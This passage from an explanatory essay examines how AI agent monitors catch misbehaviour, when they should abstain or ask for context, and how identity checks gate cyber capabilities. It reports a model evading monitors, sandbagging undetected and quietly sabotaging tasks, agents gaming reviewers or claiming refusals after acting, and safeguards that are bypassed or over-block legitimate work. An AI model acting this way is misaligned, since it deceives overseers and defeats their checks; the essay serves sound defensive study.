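An investigative agent can look for facts that aren't in that material. For the deleted branch, it could check who last worked on the branch and whether the same code exists elsewhere, if it has access to the server. Further automated investigation could compare the session with others, for instance to find out whether the same model has been deleting branches for other users. A human responder can ask the programmer what she meant and then decide what should happen to the agent, which none of the software is well placed to do.

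Layers like these reduce false alarms and cost, but their misses can add up. Suppose the probes catch 95% of serious cases, and the reviewer and the investigative agent each recognise 90% of the serious cases that reach them. If each layer examines only what the previous one passed on, the three together catch 77%. Even a careful layer added at the end can't recover a case that the probes missed.

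To find such cases, someone has to review sessions that raised no alarm. OpenAI audits its current internal traffic and tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. These methods make up for one another's weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real but include only what someone noticed. Simulated attacks can cover things that haven't happened yet, but they may not resemble what a real agent would do. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers also found gaps in the version in use in July 2026.

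OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring as one of several ways the company controls its agents, along with training models to behave well, sandboxes that confine them during research, and safeguards that block harmful activity.

### Can a monitor rely on what the agent writes?

OpenAI's approach works best if agents write down what they are really doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that this written reasoning has become less reliable. Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's internal monitors.

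These tests show what the model can do when instructed. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and in its other tests Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But the instructed tests weaken the argument for relying on the agent's own account and make activation probes more valuable.

It also complicates the company's finding that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did in a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. If two models each misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught 90 cases from one but only 45 from the other, the second would appear to misbehave half as often. Astra's results on other alignment tests suggest that much of the improvement is real, but the number of flags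 can't show how much.

Training can make this problem worse. If a company penalises a model whenever its reasoning triggers an alarm, the model may learn to leave out the alarming parts and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore aims to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

Auto mode doesn't depend on the agent's honesty in this way, because the classifier never reads the agent's reasoning. An agent that conceals a bad motive still has to issue the command, and the command may break a rule. But an agent can also take a series of steps that each look harmless while its reasoning reveals a harmful plan. Anthropic therefore regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. A company can run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that doesn't, and investigate when they disagree.

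Since September, OpenAI has also monitored all of its customers' use of Astra that involves tools, with a system similar to its internal one. The missing facts are likely to be harder to find in customers' cases, because the server and the person who gave the instruction are outside the company. In an internal case, a responder can look at the server or message the employee who gave the instruction.

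### Misses and false alarms across 22 models

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested whether 22 language models show the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as the two stages of auto mode's classifier. It contains 1,505 pairs of responses, and in each pair one response contains misbehaviour and the other doesn't. In 1,172 of the 3,010 responses, the possible misbehaviour is a harmful answer or insecure code. In 962 it is sycophancy or bias, where a hint in the question leads the model to a wrong answer. In the other 876 it is specification gaming, exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task properly.

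Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, but only loosely. The correlation between the two error rates was −0.54, where −1 would be a perfect trade-off and 0 would mean no linear relationship. A few models, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, kept both rates fairly low, while many others had higher rates of both errors than at least one other model. A company can therefore sometimes reduce both errors by switching to a better model, unless it already uses the best one available.

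When the researchers required a monitor to quote evidence for any misbehaviour it reported, it missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. If a response contains an alarming phrase, the monitor can easily quote it as evidence. The requirement did little to help it detect sycophancy, because the signs are often spread through the response rather than contained in one sentence.

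In one study, training a monitor on one kind of misbehaviour didn't reliably prepare it for others. After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on insecure code, its miss rate on that task fell from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but it missed 86% of the specification gaming in coding tasks. Training on sycophancy instead produced a monitor that missed little misbehaviour of any kind but wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category. Much larger models may generalise better, but a company that trains its monitor on past incidents shouldn't assume it will recognise new kinds of misbehaviour.

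These results are better evidence about monitors in general than about how well they judge permission. Half the responses in the benchmark contain misbehavior, far more than in real use, and the safety category consists mostly of harmful answers and insecure code. That category doesn't test whether a monitor would mistake "clean up the PR" for permission to overwrite the code's history, the kind of error behind most of the misses Anthropic examined.

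In each sycophancy case, the model answered correctly without a hint, then switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The monitor sees only the attempt made with the hint, so it can't know that the same model had answered correctly without it. It can see that the answer is wrong and agrees with the hint, but a model that would have made the same mistake anyway could have written the same response. Monitors missed a large share of these cases and raised few false alarms, so they mostly treated ambiguous responses as innocent.

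## When is it better for a monitor to abstain than to guess?

*AutoMonitor-Bench* required monitors to answer "true" or "false". A monitor that may return no verdict should do so whenever its best guess would lead to worse results, on average, than leaving the case to someone else. This comparison has to be calculated, and the answer can change completely if nobody reviews the case afterwards.

### Chow's rule

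The method for deciding when to abstain comes from research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a machine that may reject an input instead of labelling it, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in a general form. The machine calculates the expected loss from each possible label, given the information it has about the input. It chooses the label with the smallest expected loss, unless rejecting the input would lead to a smaller loss.

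A monitor that can allow or block has only two verdicts to compare. Let *p* be the probability of harm given everything the monitor sees, *M* the cost of a miss, *B* the cost of a wrongful block and *A* the cost of abstaining. If correct verdicts cost nothing, allowing costs *pM* on average and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Abstaining is the cheapest choice when *A* is smaller than both, which means that

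*A*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *A*/*B*.

Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a shared branch, and given the information available to the monitor, there is a 10% chance that the deletion would destroy work the programmer wanted to keep. Allowing a destructive deletion does 100 units of harm, because a colleague may lose weeks of work. Blocking a harmless deletion does 5 units of harm, and abstaining does 3, assuming somebody then settles the case correctly. The expected harm is 10 units for allowing the deletion, 4.5 for blocking it and 3 for abstaining, so the monitor should abstain.

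| Chance of harm | Allow | Block | Abstain | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 3 | allow |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | 3 | abstain |
| 10% | 10 | 4.5 | 3 | abstain |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 3 | block |

With these costs, abstaining has the lowest average cost whenever the chance of harm is between 3% and 40%. This range is entirely below 50% because a miss is twenty times as bad as a wrongful block. Abstaining whenever the monitor is less than 80% sure would be right if the two mistakes were equally bad and abstaining cost a fifth as much as either, as in an example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). Under that rule, a monitor that was 85% sure the deletion here was harmless would approve it, at an average cost of 15.

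The exact probability of harm matters only near the two thresholds. The monitor should abstain at both 10% and 30%, so it doesn't need to distinguish them, but it does need to distinguish 2% from 4% because a threshold lies between those values.

Abstaining helps most when allowing and blocking have the same expected loss. In the example, that happens when the chance of harm is about 4.8%, and each verdict then has an expected loss of about 4.8. (The two figures match only because a miss has a loss of 100.) If abstaining has a loss above about 4.8, it is never the best choice. Pietraszek (2005), in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, derived the general limit, which is the product of the losses from the two errors divided by their sum, or 500/105 here.

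This limit is always lower than the harm from the less serious mistake. If a miss did 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, the limit would rise only to just under 5, because the monitor could always block and do at most 5 units of harm. Abstaining therefore helps little when a wrongful block does little harm, as is often the case in Claude Code's auto mode, where a blocked agent can usually try something else. It helps more when both mistakes are serious, as when a company has to decide whether to ban someone who depends on its service for work.

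The loss from abstaining can also depend on whether the message is harmless. While a message waits for review, a harmless writer loses little, but a man with a can of petrol could set fire to the warehouse. Suppose the loss from abstaining is 2 if the message is harmless and 12 if it isn't. At a 10% chance of harm, the average loss is still 3, but the monitor should now abstain only when the chance of harm is between about 2% and 20%, according to the formulas in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013). Above 20%, waiting is too dangerous and the monitor should act at once.

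### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule requires all the costs to be in the same unit, and it is hard to compare a fire with an hour of a reviewer's time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make this objection with the example of an autopilot that hands the car back to its driver, since it is hard to put a cost on the handover.

A classifier that can abstain can be measured by how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define coverage as the share of cases the classifier answers, and risk as its average loss on those cases. Later researchers call this selective risk, and if every mistake counts the same, it is the error rate on the answered cases. A monitor that receives 1,000 messages, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong has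 a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2%. It can usually lower that risk by answering fewer messages.

A company can set a maximum risk and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum share of cases to answer and make as few mistakes as possible. Pietraszek pointed out that a limit on abstentions suits a review team of limited size. If 1,000 cases arrive every hour and people can review 20, the monitor can abstain on at most 2%. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, which is to abstain when the average loss from the best guess is above a cut-off. The three methods differ only in how they set the cut-off.

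Selective risk can be misleading when harm is rare. If 100 of 100,000 messages are real threats, a monitor that allows everything has full coverage and an error rate of 0.1%, but it misses every threat. A company should give misses more weight or report the false negative rate separately. It should also find out how many threats were among the messages the monitor declined to judge, since selective risk excludes those messages.

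### How to guarantee an error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to add abstention to an existing classifier so that its error rate will very probably stay below a chosen limit. The classifier needs a score that ranks its answers by confidence, though the score doesn't have to be a true probability. The developers set aside a sample of labelled cases, then choose the limit and a small, tolerable probability of exceeding it.

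The procedure tries a threshold and counts the mistakes among the sample cases that score above it. It then calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes. If that rate is below the limit, the procedure tries a lower threshold so that the classifier can answer more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each attempt adds a chance that a lucky sample will make the error rate look lower than it is, so the procedure divides the tolerated probability of this happening by the number of attempts.

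For instance, if a monitor answered 1,000 labelled cases without a mistake, and its developers tested only one threshold, they could be 99.9% confident that its true error rate was below 0.7%. With 50 cases and no mistakes, they could be equally confident only that it was below about 13%.

The method worked well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the classifier got about 6.5% wrong when it had to answer every time. With its error rate limited to 1%, it answered 79% of the test pictures and got 0.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much harder set, the classifier answered almost 60% of the pictures. Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be among its top five guesses for 98% of the pictures it answered.

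The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. People who want to get past a monitor break this assumption when they notice what it blocks and change their wording. A new product or a news event can also bring in messages unlike those in the sample, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Even without such changes, the guarantee covers only the average error rate, which can stay low while the monitor misses every threat. It also depends on accurate labels, because if all the labellers made the same wrong guess, the procedure counts that guess as correct.

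### Cases that look the same to the monitor

A monitor's score can depend only on what it sees. If the comedian and the sacked warehouse worker both send "I'll burn that place down" from accounts with no history, both messages get the same score. Whatever the threshold, the monitor then allows both, blocks both or abstains on both. If the review team has time for only half of such messages, the best strategy Franc and colleagues found is to choose that half at random.

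Abstaining can still be the best of these choices. Suppose 2,000 accounts send the line and 100 of them mean it. With the costs from the branch example, allowing all the messages costs 10,000, blocking them all costs 9,500, and abstaining on them all costs 6,000. But the monitor still hasn't distinguished any threats from jokes. The saving comes entirely from whoever settles the cases afterwards, who will need facts the monitor didn't have.

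More training on the same kind of data would only give the monitor a more precise estimate of that 5%.

El-Yaniv and Wiener's strongest result concerns classifiers that never make a mistake on the cases they answer. Their method starts with a finite list of possible rules, keeps every rule that fits all the training examples, and answers only when the remaining rules agree. With enough examples, it abstains on very few cases. The proof assumes that the data are "noise-free", meaning that what the classifier sees always determines the correct label. This assumption fails when the facts that decide intent lie outside the monitor's view.

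The line about burning violates that assumption. If the training examples contain it 20 times, always labeled "harmless", every remaining rule will label it harmless, so the classifier will answer with complete confidence and be wrong about the arsonist. If one of the 20 is labeled "threat", no rule fits all the examples and the method can't work.

A good probability estimate can at least show that such a case is uncertain. A monitor is well calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the cases it scores at 5% turn out to be harmful. Such a monitor would give the line about burning a score of 5%, within the range for abstaining. An overconfident monitor might give it 1%, perhaps because it learned from labellers who all guessed "harmless". It would then allow the message, with an average loss of 5, compared with 3 for abstaining.

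Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this. Many other messages really do have a 1% chance of being harmful, and the expected loss from abstaining on those is three times that from allowing them. Both kinds of message get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. To discover the problem, a company would have to randomly sample cases the monitor was confident about and investigate what the writers meant.

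### Overconfidence about some groups

A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be overconfident about particular groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets in which classifiers were known to learn misleading shortcuts. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. In a dataset of online comments, the shortcut linked toxicity to mentions of Christianity.

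When the classifiers abstained more often, their average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the lowest-accuracy group rose less or fell. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only the more confident half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the lowest-accuracy group and from 77% to 95% for the next-lowest. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the lowest-accuracy group's accuracy fell. The classifiers made many of their mistakes about these groups with high confidence, so abstaining when confidence was low didn't remove those mistakes.

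Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training classifiers to be about equally accurate for every group before letting them abstain. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

These classifiers are old, and their percentages are weak evidence about current language models. But the basic method hasn't changed much. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) still describes a confidence score with a minimum threshold, so the same thing could happen to a monitor. Suppose a monitor has learned to associate a minority dialect with threats. It would flag harmless messages in that dialect with high confidence and never abstain on them, while borderline messages from everyone else would get a second look. Abstention would then fail to help the minority speakers whom Justice Sotomayor worried outsiders would misread.

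### Do current models know when to hold back?

If a monitor produces reliable probabilities, a few lines of code can apply Chow's thresholds. Developers may find it simpler to let a language model answer "cannot tell", but that works only if the model recognises when a fact is missing. The best evidence on whether models can do this comes from tests of assistants and agents, not monitors.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises or no known answer, and others lacked a necessary detail. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose of a drug from milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting the background information and leaving only the final question. The datasets also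 contained answerable questions, to detect models that abstained too often. Another language model judged whether each reply abstained, with 88% accuracy on a sample checked by people.

Models' success at abstaining varied from almost perfect on a set of questions that nobody can answer to almost no correct abstentions on a medical set. Model size made little difference, and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. These two sometimes invented the missing detail, and they often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Instructions describing when to abstain helped, and they caused few needless abstentions.

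Later studies found a similar gap between detecting that a question can't be answered and abstaining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models were worse than their ordinary versions at abstaining, relative to how well they answered.

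This result gives some reason for hope, because it is probably easier to train a model to report uncertainty it already has than to train it to detect that uncertainty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to give a fixed "I don't know" answer, which software can detect by exact match. A monitor would need a similar fixed answer so that the rest of the system could reliably tell an abstention from a hesitant verdict.

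When an agent wrongly guesses instead of abstaining, its mistake is an action rather than an answer. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. In one task, for instance, a draft law is labeled as the 2024 version in the file's own records but as the 2025 version in the official registry. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right, and one that chooses at random between acting and abstaining gets at most 25% of pairs right.

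Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs fully right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have refused or queried. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out but only 65.4% of the others, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. By the logic of Chow's rule, Opus would be the better choice where a wrong action does far more damage than a needless refusal.

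The agents were fairly good at noticing that they lacked a tool they needed (67% of pairs fully right) and bad at handling conflicting evidence (28%). They were no more careful when an action would change something than when they only had to write a report. On some tasks, the warning signs appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent saw the sign and carried on.

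It's unclear how far these results apply to monitors. A monitor has no task to finish, so it may be less likely to fill a gap with a guess. But companies build monitors from the same kinds of model, and a monitor that invents a missing fact might invent the user's permission. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier made a similar mistake when it treated a vague remark as consent. A direct test would give monitors pairs of transcripts that differ only in whether the user's permission is visible, and would let them answer "cannot tell".

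### What happens after an abstention

In the branch example, abstaining led to a loss of 3 because somebody then settled the case correctly. If nobody does, the loss depends on the system's default. It is 10 if the system allows the deletion and 4.5 if it blocks it. The loss from abstaining also rises if the reviewer sometimes errs, and a question to the programmer is worth asking only if her answer could change the verdict. If a company adds a "cannot tell" option without deciding who will handle those cases, the default decides them, which is a less obvious form of guessing.

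Allowing doubtful cases makes sense when the possible harm is small or someone can undo it later. But attackers then only need to make the monitor unsure, which they can do by writing vague requests. Blocking doubtful cases removes the incentive to be vague, but it also hinders honest people whose work looks unusual, such as security researchers.

Holding a case postpones the choice, which is useful only if someone will decide before the delay does damage. If nobody reviews the queue, a hold has the same effect as a block, but the user takes longer to notice it. The user also has to know that the action is on hold. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agents stopped without saying so in 17.8% of the runs where they should have abstained. In another 2.6%, they carried out the action and then claimed to have refused.

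A monitor's next step can depend on which fact is missing. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that stops an agent's command when the instruction is incomplete, a fact is unverified or the agent lacks authority. The system then asks for clarification, runs a limited check or hands the case over. This is better than using one default response for every case, but the checkpoint has to detect what is missing before it can choose a response.

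A company can also give a restricted answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic had tuned the safeguards to catch some harmless requests too. It told Axios that these false positives could affect legitimate scientific and security work but should become less common (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

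Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes cybersecurity classifiers that stop clearly harmful requests and also ambiguous ones, such as a request to find weaknesses in a program, which could come from an attacker or from the program's owner. They also stop a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The classifiers don't abstain in the strict sense, because ambiguous requests trigger them just as harmful ones do. But with the weaker model, misjudging an honest user does much less harm.

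An example with invented numbers shows why a wide margin can make sense. Suppose a malicious user does 100 units of harm with a full answer and 10 with an answer from the weaker model, while an honest user loses 0.5 units by getting the weaker answer. Switching models is then better than giving the full answer once the chance that the user is malicious exceeds about 0.6%. If a complete block prevents all the harm but an honest user loses 5 units, blocking is better than the full answer only above about 4.8%.

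The margin also catches harmless requests. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models could find the same software flaws, so stopping Fable 5 from finding them probably prevented little harm. Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request, so they can rephrase it or take the work elsewhere. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it also tells users when this happens to requests about building highly capable AI, whether the model refuses them or passes them on.

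A weaker model helps only when the danger lies in what the AI would provide. The man who types "I'll burn that place down" hasn't asked for anything, so there is no answer to weaken. The agent can handle the shared branch more safely by copying it to an archive before deleting it. The programmer loses almost nothing if she did want it gone, and her colleague can get his work back if the branch held his only copy.

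## When should a monitor ask for more context, and from whom?

A monitor that abstains still lacks the fact it needs. Asking may supply it, but causes some delay and takes somebody's attention. To judge whether asking is worthwhile, the monitor can weigh these against the value of information, which is how much the expected loss falls if it can get the answer before deciding. An answer has value only if it could change the decision, so a monitor that would block an action regardless of the answer should block it without asking.

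*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes instructions that state this rule. One tells a model to ask a single concise question if missing context could change how it should respond, and otherwise to answer or refuse the request as written.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose a user tells an agent to break into a company's server and look for weak points. Companies pay for such tests, but given what the monitor can see, there is a 10% chance that this user is an intruder. As in the shared branch example, allowing a harmful action does 100 units of harm and blocking a harmless one does 5. If the monitor doesn't ask for more context, it should block the request, because blocking does 4.5 units of harm on average and allowing does 10.

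The monitor could ask the user whether the server's owner has authorised the test. Suppose that of 1,000 requests to run such a test, 900 come from honest users and 100 from intruders. When asked, 95% of the honest users say yes, while the rest misunderstand the question or never reply. Among the intruders, 30% lie and say yes.

- 885 users say yes, of whom 855 are honest and 30 are intruders. Allowing all their requests costs 30 × 100 = 3,000, and blocking them costs 855 × 5 = 4,275, so the monitor should allow them.
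- 115 users don't say yes, of whom 45 are honest and 70 are intruders. Blocking their requests costs 45 × 5 = 225, and allowing them costs 7,000, so the monitor should block them.

The total is 3,225, or about 3.2 per request. Asking therefore saves about 1.3 units per request, and the monitor should ask only if the burden of asking is smaller than that.

Asking reduces losses by less as more intruders lie. If a share *h* of them say yes, the loss from allowing everyone who says yes is 10,000*h*, while the loss from blocking them is still 4,275. The two are equal when *h* is 42.75%. Above that, the monitor should block users whatever they answer, so asking doesn't change its decision. Intruders lose little by lying, so the 30% assumed is probably too low.

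The value of the question also depends on how likely the monitor thought harm was before asking. If 30% of intruders lie, the answer can change the decision only when the chance of harm is between about 0.4% and 14%. Below that range the monitor should allow the request whatever the answer, and above it the monitor should block. The question is worth most, about 3.1 units, when the chance of harm is 4.8%, where allowing and blocking have equal expected losses. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the typical request falls below the range, so questioning everyone would mostly waste their time.

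A better question is one that honest people can answer easily and intruders can't. When customers of Anthropic's security programme link a cloud account, for instance, they have to run a command that shows they administer it. An outsider can type "yes" but can't usually run that command. (An intruder who has already taken over the account could.)

### Looking in the records first

Records are often the best source because the person or agent under suspicion can't easily change them. The monitor can also check them in seconds without interrupting anyone.

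Anthropic has some evidence that such facts help the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to find attacks the classifier would miss. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it facts about the repository, such as whether it is public and which work is unsaved.

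Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The added facts may not explain all of the improvement. Anthropic also gave the classifier rules about which data is confidential and where it may go, and the overall figure includes attacks that Apollo had already shared. Anthropic published no matching figure for harmless actions, so the classifier may have caught more attacks partly by blocking more of everything. Anthropic also warned that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

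Still, the result is worth comparing with Anthropic's earlier finding that the classifier did worse with the full transcript. A few facts chosen for the specific command may help the classifier more than everything the agent has read.

The monitor can also look for facts itself. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer agent that decides whether Codex, the company's coding agent, may take an action outside its sandbox. The reviewer receives a shortened transcript, including relevant tool outputs, and can run read-only checks for missing context, but it rarely does. Running few checks may be fine if most cases are clear, but the ability to run them helps only if the reviewer can detect when it needs more context. In the related task of checking code for errors, OpenAI found that a reviewer caught more real problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole repository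 and run the code.

Records usually show what happened, not whether anyone permitted it, and some are easy to falsify. Git, for instance, accepts any author name a person enters.

A monitor that finds nothing has to decide how long to keep looking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this choice for agents that can either search records or ask a person. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and *a* the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

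*pa*(1 − *a*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *a*)^*k*).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the team wrote down its decision about the branch, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the note if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. The next search's chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that there is no note. At some point, asking the programmer takes less effort than continuing to search.

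Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. A monitor could similarly hold the deletion, ask the programmer about it, and let the agent continue the rest of the clean-up. Their model assumes that people answer correctly, which is a reasonable assumption about the programmer but not about an intruder.

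### Asking the user

The programmer knows what she meant by "clean up" and has no reason to lie about it, but she may approve a command without reading it. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

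The testers said "yes" in 86% of harmful cases, well above the level of about 43% at which a "yes" stopped being useful in the calculation above. Under the same assumptions, a monitor that would otherwise block a command shouldn't allow it because a user clicked "approve" on a routine prompt. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a programmer who could lose her own work.

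How a monitor asks probably affects the answer it gets. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people also seem to read them more carefully. A monitor that asks one question, naming the three shared branches and who else uses them, is therefore likely to get a better answer than one that asks for approval of a dozen commands.

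If the user may be the danger, as the sacked warehouse worker may be, asking directly about intent is nearly useless. A chatbot might learn more by asking what happened, because a comedian can easily explain about the club, while a man who wants to hide his plan has to invent a story. But his story may be convincing, and a frightened or embarrassed person may sound unconvincing even when telling the truth.

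### Asking the agent

The agent can often explain why it chose an action, but it is an unreliable source on whether the user allowed it. An agent that has decided to delete a branch has usually interpreted its instructions as permission. If it answers "yes, this is authorised" in nearly every harmful case, its answer has no value, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. An agent may also learn which explanations get its actions approved. OpenAI watches for attempts by Codex to game its reviewer and stops the agent after repeated denials.

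A monitor can still usefully ask the agent where to look for evidence. If the agent is about to cancel "job abc123", it could point to the command that returned this name, and the monitor could check that command's output. The monitor would then be using the agent's explanation only to find the evidence faster.

### Verified identity

Unverifiable claims matter most often in security testing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which looks the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

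OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun to check in advance who security professionals are, and to relax some safeguards for those who pass. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the model, the user, and the evidence that the user can be trusted.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from a test made up of requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available through Red, completed 95.0% of them. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for everyone else.

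To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and use a physical security key, and OpenAI may still refuse. Red is open only to approved organisations. An independent researcher with an excellent record would therefore have got little more help than a stranger with the requests in that test.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
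|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Defending systems, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations, and individuals on paid plans | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed together with the US government | None |

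Individuals need government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised industry accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work.

These rules leave out some honest people. Nobody on Anthropic's free plan can join, freelancers can't get the tiers for offensive work, and a good firm founded six months ago may have to wait. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it might also refuse organisations it couldn't verify, and that it considered whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI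 doesn't allow approved users to offer Daybreak to their own customers.

The calculation shows why companies accept this. Suppose 60% of the honest users in the server example can pass an identity check, but only 2% of the intruders can. If the monitor allows the 542 users who pass and blocks the rest, the average loss is 2.0, compared with 3.2 for asking. But the monitor now blocks 360 honest users instead of 45, and these users, who may only lack the right documents, bear nine-tenths of the remaining loss.

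Knowing who someone is also doesn't establish what they are authorised to do. A real security professional can attack the wrong company, or a client's system that she has no permission to touch. Anthropic therefore asks companies' and governments' own testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The monitor still can't see that approval, but the team is identifiable and can lose its reputation and its access if it breaks the rules.

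### Do models notice what is missing?

To ask for a missing fact, a monitor has to notice the gap and choose the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025), an early test of this, gave models problems with one necessary fact removed and a list of possible questions. If the problem is how many eggs Janet has left after eating one, for example, the right question is how many she started with. The best models chose the right question over 90% of the time in school mathematics, but less than half the time in logic and planning. Their logic scores hardly changed when only problems they could solve with the fact restored were counted.

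Those models are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble on realistic tasks. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave agents 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps or contradictions, most of which became apparent during the work. The agents could ask a simulated person for help. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information at the start, but only 39% when it had to decide for itself what to ask. It asked about 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and solved 5% of the tasks.

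The scoring is harsh because an agent must fill every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps would find all four in only 14% of attempts. The share of gaps found is therefore a better guide than the pass rate to how well a monitor might do when it lacks just one fact.

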